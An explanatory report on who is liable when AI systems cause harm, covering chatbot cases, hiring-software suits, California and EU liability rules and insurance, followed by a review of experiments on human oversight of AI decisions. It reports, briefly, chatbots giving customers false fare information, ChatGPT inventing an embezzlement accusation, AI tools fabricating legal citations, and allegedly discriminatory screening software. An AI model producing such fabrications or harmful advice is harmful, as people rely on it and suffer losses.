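In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this was in effect a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". People often repeat that description as if it were Air Canada's own wording. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site.

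That passage made the ruling famous, but Moffatt won under an older rule, negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement. Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

This rule does not require a company to guarantee every answer. An airline that had tested its chatbot on thousands of fare questions and corrected the mistakes could argue that it had taken reasonable care. The customer's reliance must also be reasonable, so a customer who relied on a chatbot's promise of free flights for life would probably lose.

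The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The prices it listed differ by $670.88, but it made two $10 addition errors that each lowered the award.

The ruling does not bind any court. In a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, but considers it a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Air Canada said its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so the ruling left that important defence untested, and a company that does produce its terms might do better.

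### Later chatbot cases

In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon found that this was false and never published it. The court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors. It also found no proof of negligence or loss. Moffatt, by contrast, had believed the chatbot and paid for two flights.

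A general warning that a chatbot makes mistakes may help a company, but it should carry less weight when a bank's chatbot answers questions about the bank's own fees. The bank knows the correct answer, and customers have good reason to expect it.

In the same month, a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character Technologies over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed that approach.

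In September 2025, a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded. The order did not include compensation.

### Reaching the vendor

Moffatt had an obvious defendant, but someone rejected by a hundred employers might prefer to sue the one company that supplied all of them with screening software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued one such supplier, Workday, in February 2023. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform, and every employer rejected him, often within minutes.

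US employment discrimination laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), Judge Rita Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that it could be an agent, since employers had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it. As the plaintiff, Mobley, alleged, the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" and did more than apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way". A filter that removes applicants without a driving licence because the employer requires one would be much closer to a mere tool.

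An agent normally works under the control of the person it acts for. Chang argues that employers can have this control without seeing how Workday's software ranks people, because the law requires only a right of control, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can switch off features, audit results, overrule individual recommendations or end the contract. A lawyer is likewise a client's agent, even though the client doesn't direct every judgement the lawyer makes.

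This is a good answer as long as employers have those powers in practice. It also means a vendor could become liable because its customers delegated too much, while the employers remain liable for their own hiring.

Mobley has not yet proved discrimination. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed older applicants across the country to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up this group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people. It says applicants reported the same rejections and lack of replies from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The judge will hear the motion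 on 9 March 2027.

Workday also argues that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from policies that are neutral on their face but discriminatory in effect, HR Dive reports. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that the judge has let claims under California law continue.

The dispute over who was scored shows a practical problem with suing a vendor. An applicant who receives an email from the employer may have no way to learn which software features the employer had switched on. Even if Workday could be liable under the agent theory, she might be unable to prove that its software affected her.

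### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to vendors, deployers and anyone else who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. These defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 does not create automatic liability. Suppose a bank's AI agent sends a customer's $8,000 to the wrong account. The customer must still establish a claim, such as negligence or breach of contract. The bank may argue that she typed the wrong account number, that somebody else was partly at fault, or that the error was not foreseeable, but it may not argue in its defense that the agent chose the account by itself.

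A company could use the defence of foreseeability to revive part of the forbidden argument by saying that nobody could have predicted a particular output, which is close to what Matthias said about learning machines. But courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and a bank that lets software make payments can foresee that some will go astray.

Since October, a similar Connecticut law, SB 5, has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Jordan Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

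### Software as a product in Europe

An injured customer in the European Union will find it easier to claim against the manufacturer under new rules. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the recast Product Liability Directive, covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless, and it counts software as a product. This includes software that customers use through the cloud, according to a recital reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*.

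Suppose an app recommends ten times the usual dose of insulin, and a man with diabetes ends up in hospital. He must prove that the app was defective, that he suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. The Directive helps him in several ways.

| Problem | Rule |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer holds the test results | Once his claim is plausible, the court can order it to disclose relevant evidence |
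| The manufacturer does not disclose them | The court presumes that the app was defective |
| The app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm, or obviously malfunctioned | The court presumes that it was defective |
| He has proved the defect but not that it caused his injury | The court presumes causation if the injury is typical of such a defect |
| The technology makes proof excessively difficult | The court presumes the defect, causation or both, if he shows that they are likely |

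The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although some countries restrict this defence.

Even if a nurse should have noticed the absurd dose, her mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, though the patient's own carelessness might. The manufacturer also cannot limit its liability to the patient by contract, so a cap like the one in Doctronic's terms of service would not protect it from this kind of claim.

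The Directive also partly answers Matthias's argument about machines that change after sale. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning. A manufacturer that still controls the software cannot escape liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect.

However, the Directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss, so Matthias's executive, who lost money when a slow lift made him miss a meeting, would still get nothing. This also excludes the most common harms in lending and public benefits, such as a wrongly refused loan or a false debt.

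Moffatt's claim would fail for the same reason. Even a customer physically injured by a chatbot's advice could face a dispute over whether the advice was a product, because the recital states that information is not a product and gives media files, e-books and source code as examples. An answer that software generates on the spot looks more like a malfunction than a sentence in a book, but no court has settled this under the new rules.

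Many countries will miss the 9 December deadline for putting the Directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) reports that Slovakia has since finished, but that Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania had not as of late November. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

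A customer in a country that has missed the deadline for putting the Directive into national law generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. She has to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can. In every country, the old rules still apply to products put on the market before the deadline, so disputes over what counts as a product under those rules could continue for years.

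### The directive that the EU dropped

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, which can cover financial loss if national law allows it. The directive would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof, according to a 2024 text from the Council of the European Union. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), the Commission took the proposal off its work programme on 11 February 2025, and no successor is planned.

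Suppose a lender ignores its software supplier's instructions and the software wrongly rejects a woman's loan application. Under the proposal, she could have asked a court to order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system. If she proved the lender was at fault, the court could sometimes have presumed that the fault caused the rejection. She now depends on her country's ordinary rules of evidence.

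The GDPR entitles a customer to an explanation of an automated refusal, and to compensation if a breach of the GDPR harmed her. The EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive would have made an existing claim for compensation easier to prove, but would not have created a new right to compensation.

### Professionals who sign AI-written work

A lawyer who signs a document is responsible for it even if software wrote it. In *Ayinde v. Haringey*, a barrister representing a homeless man against a London council cited five non-existent cases. A judge ordered her and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each. In June 2025 the High Court considered their conduct alongside that of a solicitor in an £89.4 million claim against a bank. The solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist.

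The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. Lawyers have the same duty when they rely on a trainee's work, so the court did not need a separate legal theory for AI. It referred the lawyers in the case to their regulators and decided not to start contempt proceedings.

American courts have become stricter since the first fines. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, because she thought fines were not deterring others. In September a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 after finding that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. It refused to make him pay the other side's costs, partly because the opposing lawyers had not noticed the fabrications either.

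The duty to check also applies outside the courts. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report that contained invented references. The report, written for the Australian government, was about an automated system for penalising welfare recipients.

Fines and disciplinary referrals do not compensate the client. She would have to sue for professional negligence and show that the mistake caused her a loss, which is difficult if her case was hopeless anyway. But practising lawyers in England must carry professional indemnity insurance, so if she wins there will usually be money to pay her. An airline or a shop that uses a chatbot may not have this insurance.

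### Indemnities and insurance

A company that has to compensate a customer may try to pass the cost on to its AI vendor, for example through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have offered some business customers indemnities against copyright claims over AI output, but these do not cover wrong advice about a fare or a drug. Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's total liability, often at a year's fees.

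An indemnity is worth only what the vendor can pay. A start-up with $2 million in assets and $10 million of insurance can credibly promise to cover $8 million of losses. Without the insurance, it could pay only $2 million. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, builds a formal model of such promises in which a provider that loses its insurance can pay only from its own capital. He does not estimate how often providers lose their insurance.

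Such losses of cover became more likely in January 2026, when Verisk, whose standard policy forms many US insurers use, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to add. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation, arising from generative AI. Because it concerns systems that create content, it probably does not apply to an ordinary credit score.

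Even before 2026, a general liability policy would not normally have covered Moffatt's loss, because it was purely financial. Companies buy professional or technology cover for such losses, but at least one insurer, W. R. Berkley, has drafted a much wider AI exclusion for some professional policies. In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) warns insurance brokers that the new product liability law may leave gaps in businesses' existing policies, though the insurance industry has an interest in selling more cover.

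### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a garden shop in California runs a chatbot built on a vendor's language model. A customer asks if she can use a charcoal heater in her closed garage, and the chatbot tells her she can. She gets carbon monoxide poisoning, which costs her $300,000 in medical bills and lost wages.

| Stage | What happens | Where the claim can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Customer against shop | A jury finds the shop careless but holds her 20% responsible for ignoring the label, so she is owed $240,000 | She did not save the conversation, or the jury finds that the shop tested the chatbot properly |
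| Shop against vendor | The contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, $24,000 | The indemnity covers only copyright claims, or the shop broke the terms of use |
| Shop against insurer | The policy excludes generative AI, so the insurer pays nothing | The owner never noticed the exclusion when she renewed the policy |

The shop must pay the remaining $216,000. If it has only $90,000 that a court can reach, and no other debts, the customer receives at most $114,000, less than half of what the jury awarded her. AB 316 worked as intended, because the shop could not blame the chatbot, but the law does not ensure that the shop can pay.

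She could also sue the vendor. The cap in the shop's contract does not bind her, because she never signed it, but she would have to show that the vendor was at fault or that its software was a defective product. The vendor would reply that the shop wrote the chatbot's instructions and chose to use it for safety advice. If a jury blamed both companies, a California court could make the vendor pay the full $240,000, because defendants there are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills.

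Without the exclusion, the insurer could have paid her in full, apart from any deductible the shop had to cover. A regulator could prevent this shortfall by requiring companies to have insurance before they use AI for advice that could injure someone, as many countries already do for driving. The requirement would cost careful companies money too, and small ones might give up their chatbots. It would also give insurers a reason to ask how a chatbot had been tested before a customer relied on it.

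## Does human review improve AI decisions?

An insurer might be more willing to cover the garden shop's chatbot if an employee read every answer before a customer saw it. Many laws on automated decisions are based on the same expectation that a person who checks a machine's output will catch its mistakes. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI, and whether they find an improvement depends partly on what they compare the human-AI pair with.

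### Better than people, worse than the best

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI, such as a language model. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

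Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that researchers can combine tests with different scales:

g = J × (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups, and J is a number just below 1 that corrects a bias in small samples. With 20 people in each group, J is about 0.98. If claims handlers' scores on a 100-point test have a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.53 is a gain of about 5 points and a g of −0.35 is a shortfall of 3.5.

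Some invented scores show how both results can hold at once.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Compared with the person | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is stronger | 70 | 90 | 82 | +12 | −8 |
| Person is stronger | 85 | 70 | 87 | +2 | +2 |

The first comparison is relevant to a clinic that has only doctors and is considering buying AI. A clinic that already has a good AI and is deciding whether a doctor should check it needs to know how the AI performs alone, which most experiments never measured. The second comparison is also slightly too demanding, because picking the better score after the experiment favours whichever side got lucky.

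In the 2026 data, AI raised people's performance most where the AI alone outperformed the person alone, so people had more to gain. Results were also better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues call these patterns exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier review by the same three researchers, covered over 100 experiments from before language models dominated the field. People working with AI again performed worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Combining them helped where people were stronger than the AI and hurt where the AI was stronger. The two reviews share almost no studies, so the shortfall is less likely to be specific to one kind of software.

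The researchers list several limits to the 2026 analysis. The experiments varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular use. The 171 results came from only 54 experiments, and leaving out the eight most unusual ones shrinks the shortfall to −0.20. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made only small checks. The review covers only peer-reviewed papers in English, so it will tend to lag behind the newest models. It also excludes simple predictive models, so it provides no direct evidence about ordinary credit scores. The 2024 review, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, comes closer to that case.

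Breast screening shows how much AI support can improve on people working alone. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the medical evidence, reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and that their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI. But no group of women had AI alone, so the trial cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

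### What a reviewer corrects and what she spoils

A reviewer improves a system's decisions only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. Suppose the system is wrong in a share e of cases. The reviewer corrects a share c of those mistakes, and wrongly changes a share s of the decisions that were right. Her review reduces the number of mistakes when

c × e > s × (1 − e).

Human review can add more mistakes than it removes when the AI system is already accurate. Suppose a lender's reviewer corrects half of the system's mistakes and wrongly changes 2% of its correct decisions. If the system gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, she corrects 50 and introduces 18 new mistakes. If a better version gets only 20 wrong, she corrects 10 and introduces about 20, even though she is just as careful. At these rates, her review increases the total number of mistakes once the system's error rate falls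 below about 4%.

This arithmetic treats all mistakes as equally bad. The lender may still have good reason to keep her if the 10 mistakes she corrects would have done much more harm than the 20 she adds.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, infer from the 2024 review that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. This does not follow, because as a model improves, a human-AI team can fall further behind the model working alone even while the team's own results get better.

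### Accepting bad advice

Automation bias lowers c, the share of mistakes that a reviewer corrects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

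| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They also disagreed with about 18% of its correct suggestions. At those rates, their review would have been more accurate than the AI alone only if more than 28% of the suggestions were wrong. For the inexperienced radiologists, that threshold is about 51%.

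These percentages do not apply directly to hospitals. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. Radiologists might rely more on a more reliable system, which would lower both the share of mistakes they correct and the share of good suggestions they wrongly change. The experiment also compared good advice with bad advice and included no group without advice.

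*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment with a more hopeful result for experts. Nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels on brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way.

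A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. A reviewer who checks only what the system flags will miss such cases, and this study suggests that even someone who checks everything may look less carefully where there is no flag.

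Training and extra research may not be enough to prevent this. Another trial that Sánchez reviews involved 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course in using AI. Those given suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those given suggestions without them. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show how much it helped. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people without specialist knowledge long answers from GPT-4 to check online. They became more confident in the answers after checking, even when the answers were wrong. In a separate experiment, reading arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong, but did not improve their results overall.

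People defer to other people as well. In one experiment in Sánchez's review, doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Discounting good advice

Reviewers can also fail by ignoring advice that is better than their own judgement. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who estimated the chance that patients had various chest conditions. The radiologists saw an X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers judged these estimates against the combined opinion of five specialists.

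The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was very confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, also improved their accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own information, which the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

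A hypothetical patient shows how the second error does harm. The patient has a 10% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one, so the odds become 4 to 9, or 31%. The AI then flags the same shadow and nothing else. Its flag adds no information, so the probability should stay at 31%. If the radiologist counts the flag as fresh evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 64%. If she also distrusts the AI and multiplies only by two, she gets 47%, which is still too high. A radiologist who underestimates the AI's accuracy can therefore still make a worse estimate with it than without it.

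In the researchers' model, the double counting can make a person less accurate with AI than without it, whereas underweighting a useful prediction would by itself only waste part of its value.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people gave AI advice too little weight. According to Sánchez, a trial with 50 doctors and GPT-4 is consistent with this finding. The doctors scored 76% on difficult written cases with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The researchers did not test why the doctors gained so little from the model, but they suggest that the doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions or written poor prompts. GPT-4 is now an old model, and doctors would lose more by ignoring a stronger one.

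Agarwal's co-author Pranav Rajpurkar told RSNA (2025), a radiologists' society, that "we're stuck between distrust and dependence". The mammography and X-ray experiments are compatible, because a person who cannot tell when a system is wrong will sometimes accept its errors and sometimes overrule its correct answers. Telling reviewers to trust AI less would lead them to accept fewer errors but overrule more correct answers.

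### Does relying on AI erode skill?

A reviewer can catch a system's mistakes only if she could do the work herself. In a study published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies, camera examinations of the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

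The comparison was not randomised, and other doctors soon disputed it. Margondai and colleagues summarise the published objections. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. The study did not report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera. Other measures, such as the number of adenomas per examination, did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill.

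A later Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after they lost it. The inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI, but the trial found no lasting gain or loss.

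This does not overturn the Polish result, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. Even so, the loss would matter in a hospital that uses AI every day and needs its doctors to cope when the system fails. The Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a moderate decline. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The trial also did not count growths smaller than 5 mm.

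By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had learned without it, but the study covered only six doctors. For now, skill loss is a plausible risk supported by one disputed study. Research on pilots gives some further reason for concern. Margondai and colleagues report that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next, the abilities a reviewer most needs.

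### From experiments to regulated work

Regulated work differs from these experiments in ways that could make review either better or worse. A radiologist who misses a cancer in a hospital, rather than in a study, could harm a patient and face a lawsuit, which might encourage more careful review. But experiments often include many errors so that researchers can measure them, and a clerk who meets one error in 500 files may find it much harder to stay alert. Experiments also need a right answer to score against, which some regulated decisions lack. A lender can check whether a borrower repaid, but cannot look up whether refusing applicants with a 12% risk of default was the right policy.

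*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and official documents to examine what governments expect of reviewers. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". None of these seven defined the word precisely.

Green argues that the policies' promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt bad systems and blame front-line staff for the results, and that most evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies ask of them. For example, observers of a London police trial of live facial recognition found that officers judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges, by contrast, often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and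 several studies found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score.

Some of the evidence in Green's own survey favors human review. He cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His survey also predates the wide use of language models. Green still makes a strong case against assuming that review works, but a weaker one against review by staff who have information the system lacks.

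For *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many of those automating recruitment were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement. The employers had volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding does not show how common the problem is across the UK.

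The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example in which software sorts job applicants into colour-coded groups. A hiring manager weighs up the scores, profiles and answers of the successful candidates, but rejects the "red" group with a click. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants are red and the software has misjudged 30 of them. The manager will find none of the 30, however carefully she reads the successful candidates' files. The company's records will not show these mistakes either, just as a lender's records do not show its wrongful refusals.

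Hospital records show more clearly what reviewers do over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, read by 389 radiologists in one US health system. The radiologists agreed with the AI in 97% of cases when it found no clot and in 84% when it flagged one. They rejected 30% of its flags in the first year but 12% by the second.

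The fall in the override rate could mean that the radiologists had learned how reliable the flags were, or that they had stopped questioning them. It is impossible to tell which from the rate alone, because it doesn't measure whether the rejections were correct. If 12 of 100 flags are false, a radiologist who correctly rejects only those 12 has the same 12% override rate as one who rejects 12 real clots, even though the second has endangered 12 patients and accepted all the false alarms.

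Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also looked at patients who returned for another scan within 30 days. Where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not find, a radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54% of the later scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or the treatment may have worked. Death rates stayed roughly the same after the AI was introduced, even though each radiologist read nearly twice as many scans a month. That is reassuring about the arrangement as a whole, but it does not show what radiologists contributed by disagreeing with the AI.

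Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags and others rejected almost none. Patients with similar scans could therefore get different diagnoses depending on who was on duty, a problem that organisations often hope AI will solve.

### Other reasons to keep a reviewer

Human review can serve purposes besides accuracy, such as treating the applicant with respect, hearing an appeal, noticing that the system is failing, or making its use acceptable to the public. These aims could justify a reviewer who does not make decisions more accurate on average, but the evidence that review achieves them is uneven.

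The evidence on dignity mostly concerns how people feel. Green cites studies in which people considered algorithms' decisions less fair and less trustworthy than humans' decisions, and found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. Some also argue on principle that justice sometimes requires a person to consider an individual's circumstances, whatever the effect on error rates. Neither supports the hiring manager who clicks "reject" on 600 people without opening their files, because she hasn't considered their cases.

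Appeals seem more likely to improve decisions, because the applicant can bring new facts. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists did better when they received the patient's history, but not when they received the AI's prediction. An appeal could help similarly if, for example, a plumber produces a contract that was missing from his loan file. This is an inference from one medical experiment, which did not test appeals. Green also points out that appeals do not help people who never complain. The ICO found that employers probably needed more safeguards than they had.

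Case-by-case review is poorly suited to finding systematic errors. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently tested it. According to Sánchez, researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors received the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not have seen the pattern from any single case. Counting how often they disagreed with the alerts might have revealed it. Sánchez proposes override rates as a possible safety indicator, but says they still need testing.

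Legitimacy is the hardest of these benefits to assess, since a reviewer can make people trust a system whether or not it deserves trust. The ICO's research found the public generally comfortable with automated filtering of CVs but wary of tools that profile people, such as online behavioural assessments. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" to mean mentioning a human in the loop to make a system look better than it is. Green would require a public agency, before it uses an algorithm, to publish evidence that its proposed oversight works and to get public approval. An agency could reasonably answer that it wants its reviewers to hear appeals and does not expect them to improve the average score. It would then need to show that people know how to make appeals and that reviewers have time to hear them.

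## How can the work be split between machine and person?

Organisations can choose which cases people see and which parts of the work they do on each. For example, a hiring manager who rejects 600 applicants with one click could instead spend an hour on the 20 files with the least certain software ratings. This would take little extra staff time and might identify some misjudged applicants. Engineers have been looking for a rule to guide such choices since at least 1951.

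### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues published a report on the future of air traffic control. It included a list of 11 abilities, which de Winter and Dodou (2011) reproduce in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*.

| People did better in 1951 | Machines did better in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
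| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Recalling relevant facts from a large store | Deductive reasoning and calculation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Unlike the common rule, which assigns patterns to machines, Fitts and his colleagues counted perceiving patterns as a human strength, along with inductive reasoning and recalling facts from a large store. Software now competes with people at all three. The researchers had warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future".

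Judgement has passed to machines more slowly than routine work has. In 1960 the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider wanted people to set goals, choose criteria and evaluate results while computers did the routine work, as Tong (2026) recounts in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*.

De Winter and Dodou defend Fitts's list because it captures the main pattern in automation, that organisations automate what machines do better. But they treat it as a theory that explains past choices, not as a guide for engineers. A manager can't use it to allocate a task that people and machines both do well, such as reading a payslip.

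*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and lets the designer set a different level of automation for each. A lender might let software collect bank statements and estimate the risk by itself, have an officer approve or refuse the loan, and then let software pay out the money. Before setting the levels, the designer should ask how each would affect the officer's workload, awareness and skill, then how reliable the software is and how serious its mistakes would be.

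Sharing a single stage of a task between people and software can be worse than giving it to one of them. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports a simulation experiment in which performance was significantly worse when people and software generated options together than when either did so alone. Letting the software choose between options reduced operators' workload and improved their awareness of the situation, but performance improved only slightly.

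Automation can increase without reducing human control. Tong describes Ben Shneiderman's argument that designers should aim for high levels of both, as in a digital camera that measures the light and steadies the image while the photographer controls the picture. A loan officer, for example, would have more control if she could correct an applicant's income and immediately see the risk estimate change.

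### The objection to fixed lists

Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" cannot work, because automation changes the job that remains and people have to adapt their skills and routines. They would replace the question of what people and machines should each do with "How do we make them get along together?"

Suppose a loan officer handles 40 files a day, of which 36 are easy, and her bank gives the easy ones to a model. Her old error rate on hard files is then a poor guide to her new one. She used to notice an odd payslip because she had seen 30 ordinary ones that morning, and she no longer sees those. If the bank fills the time this frees with more hard files, so that she still handles 40 a day, she may also tire sooner.

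This objection applies less to Parasuraman and colleagues, who wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Predicting how it will change that activity is harder. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with the researcher David Kaber that models based on levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

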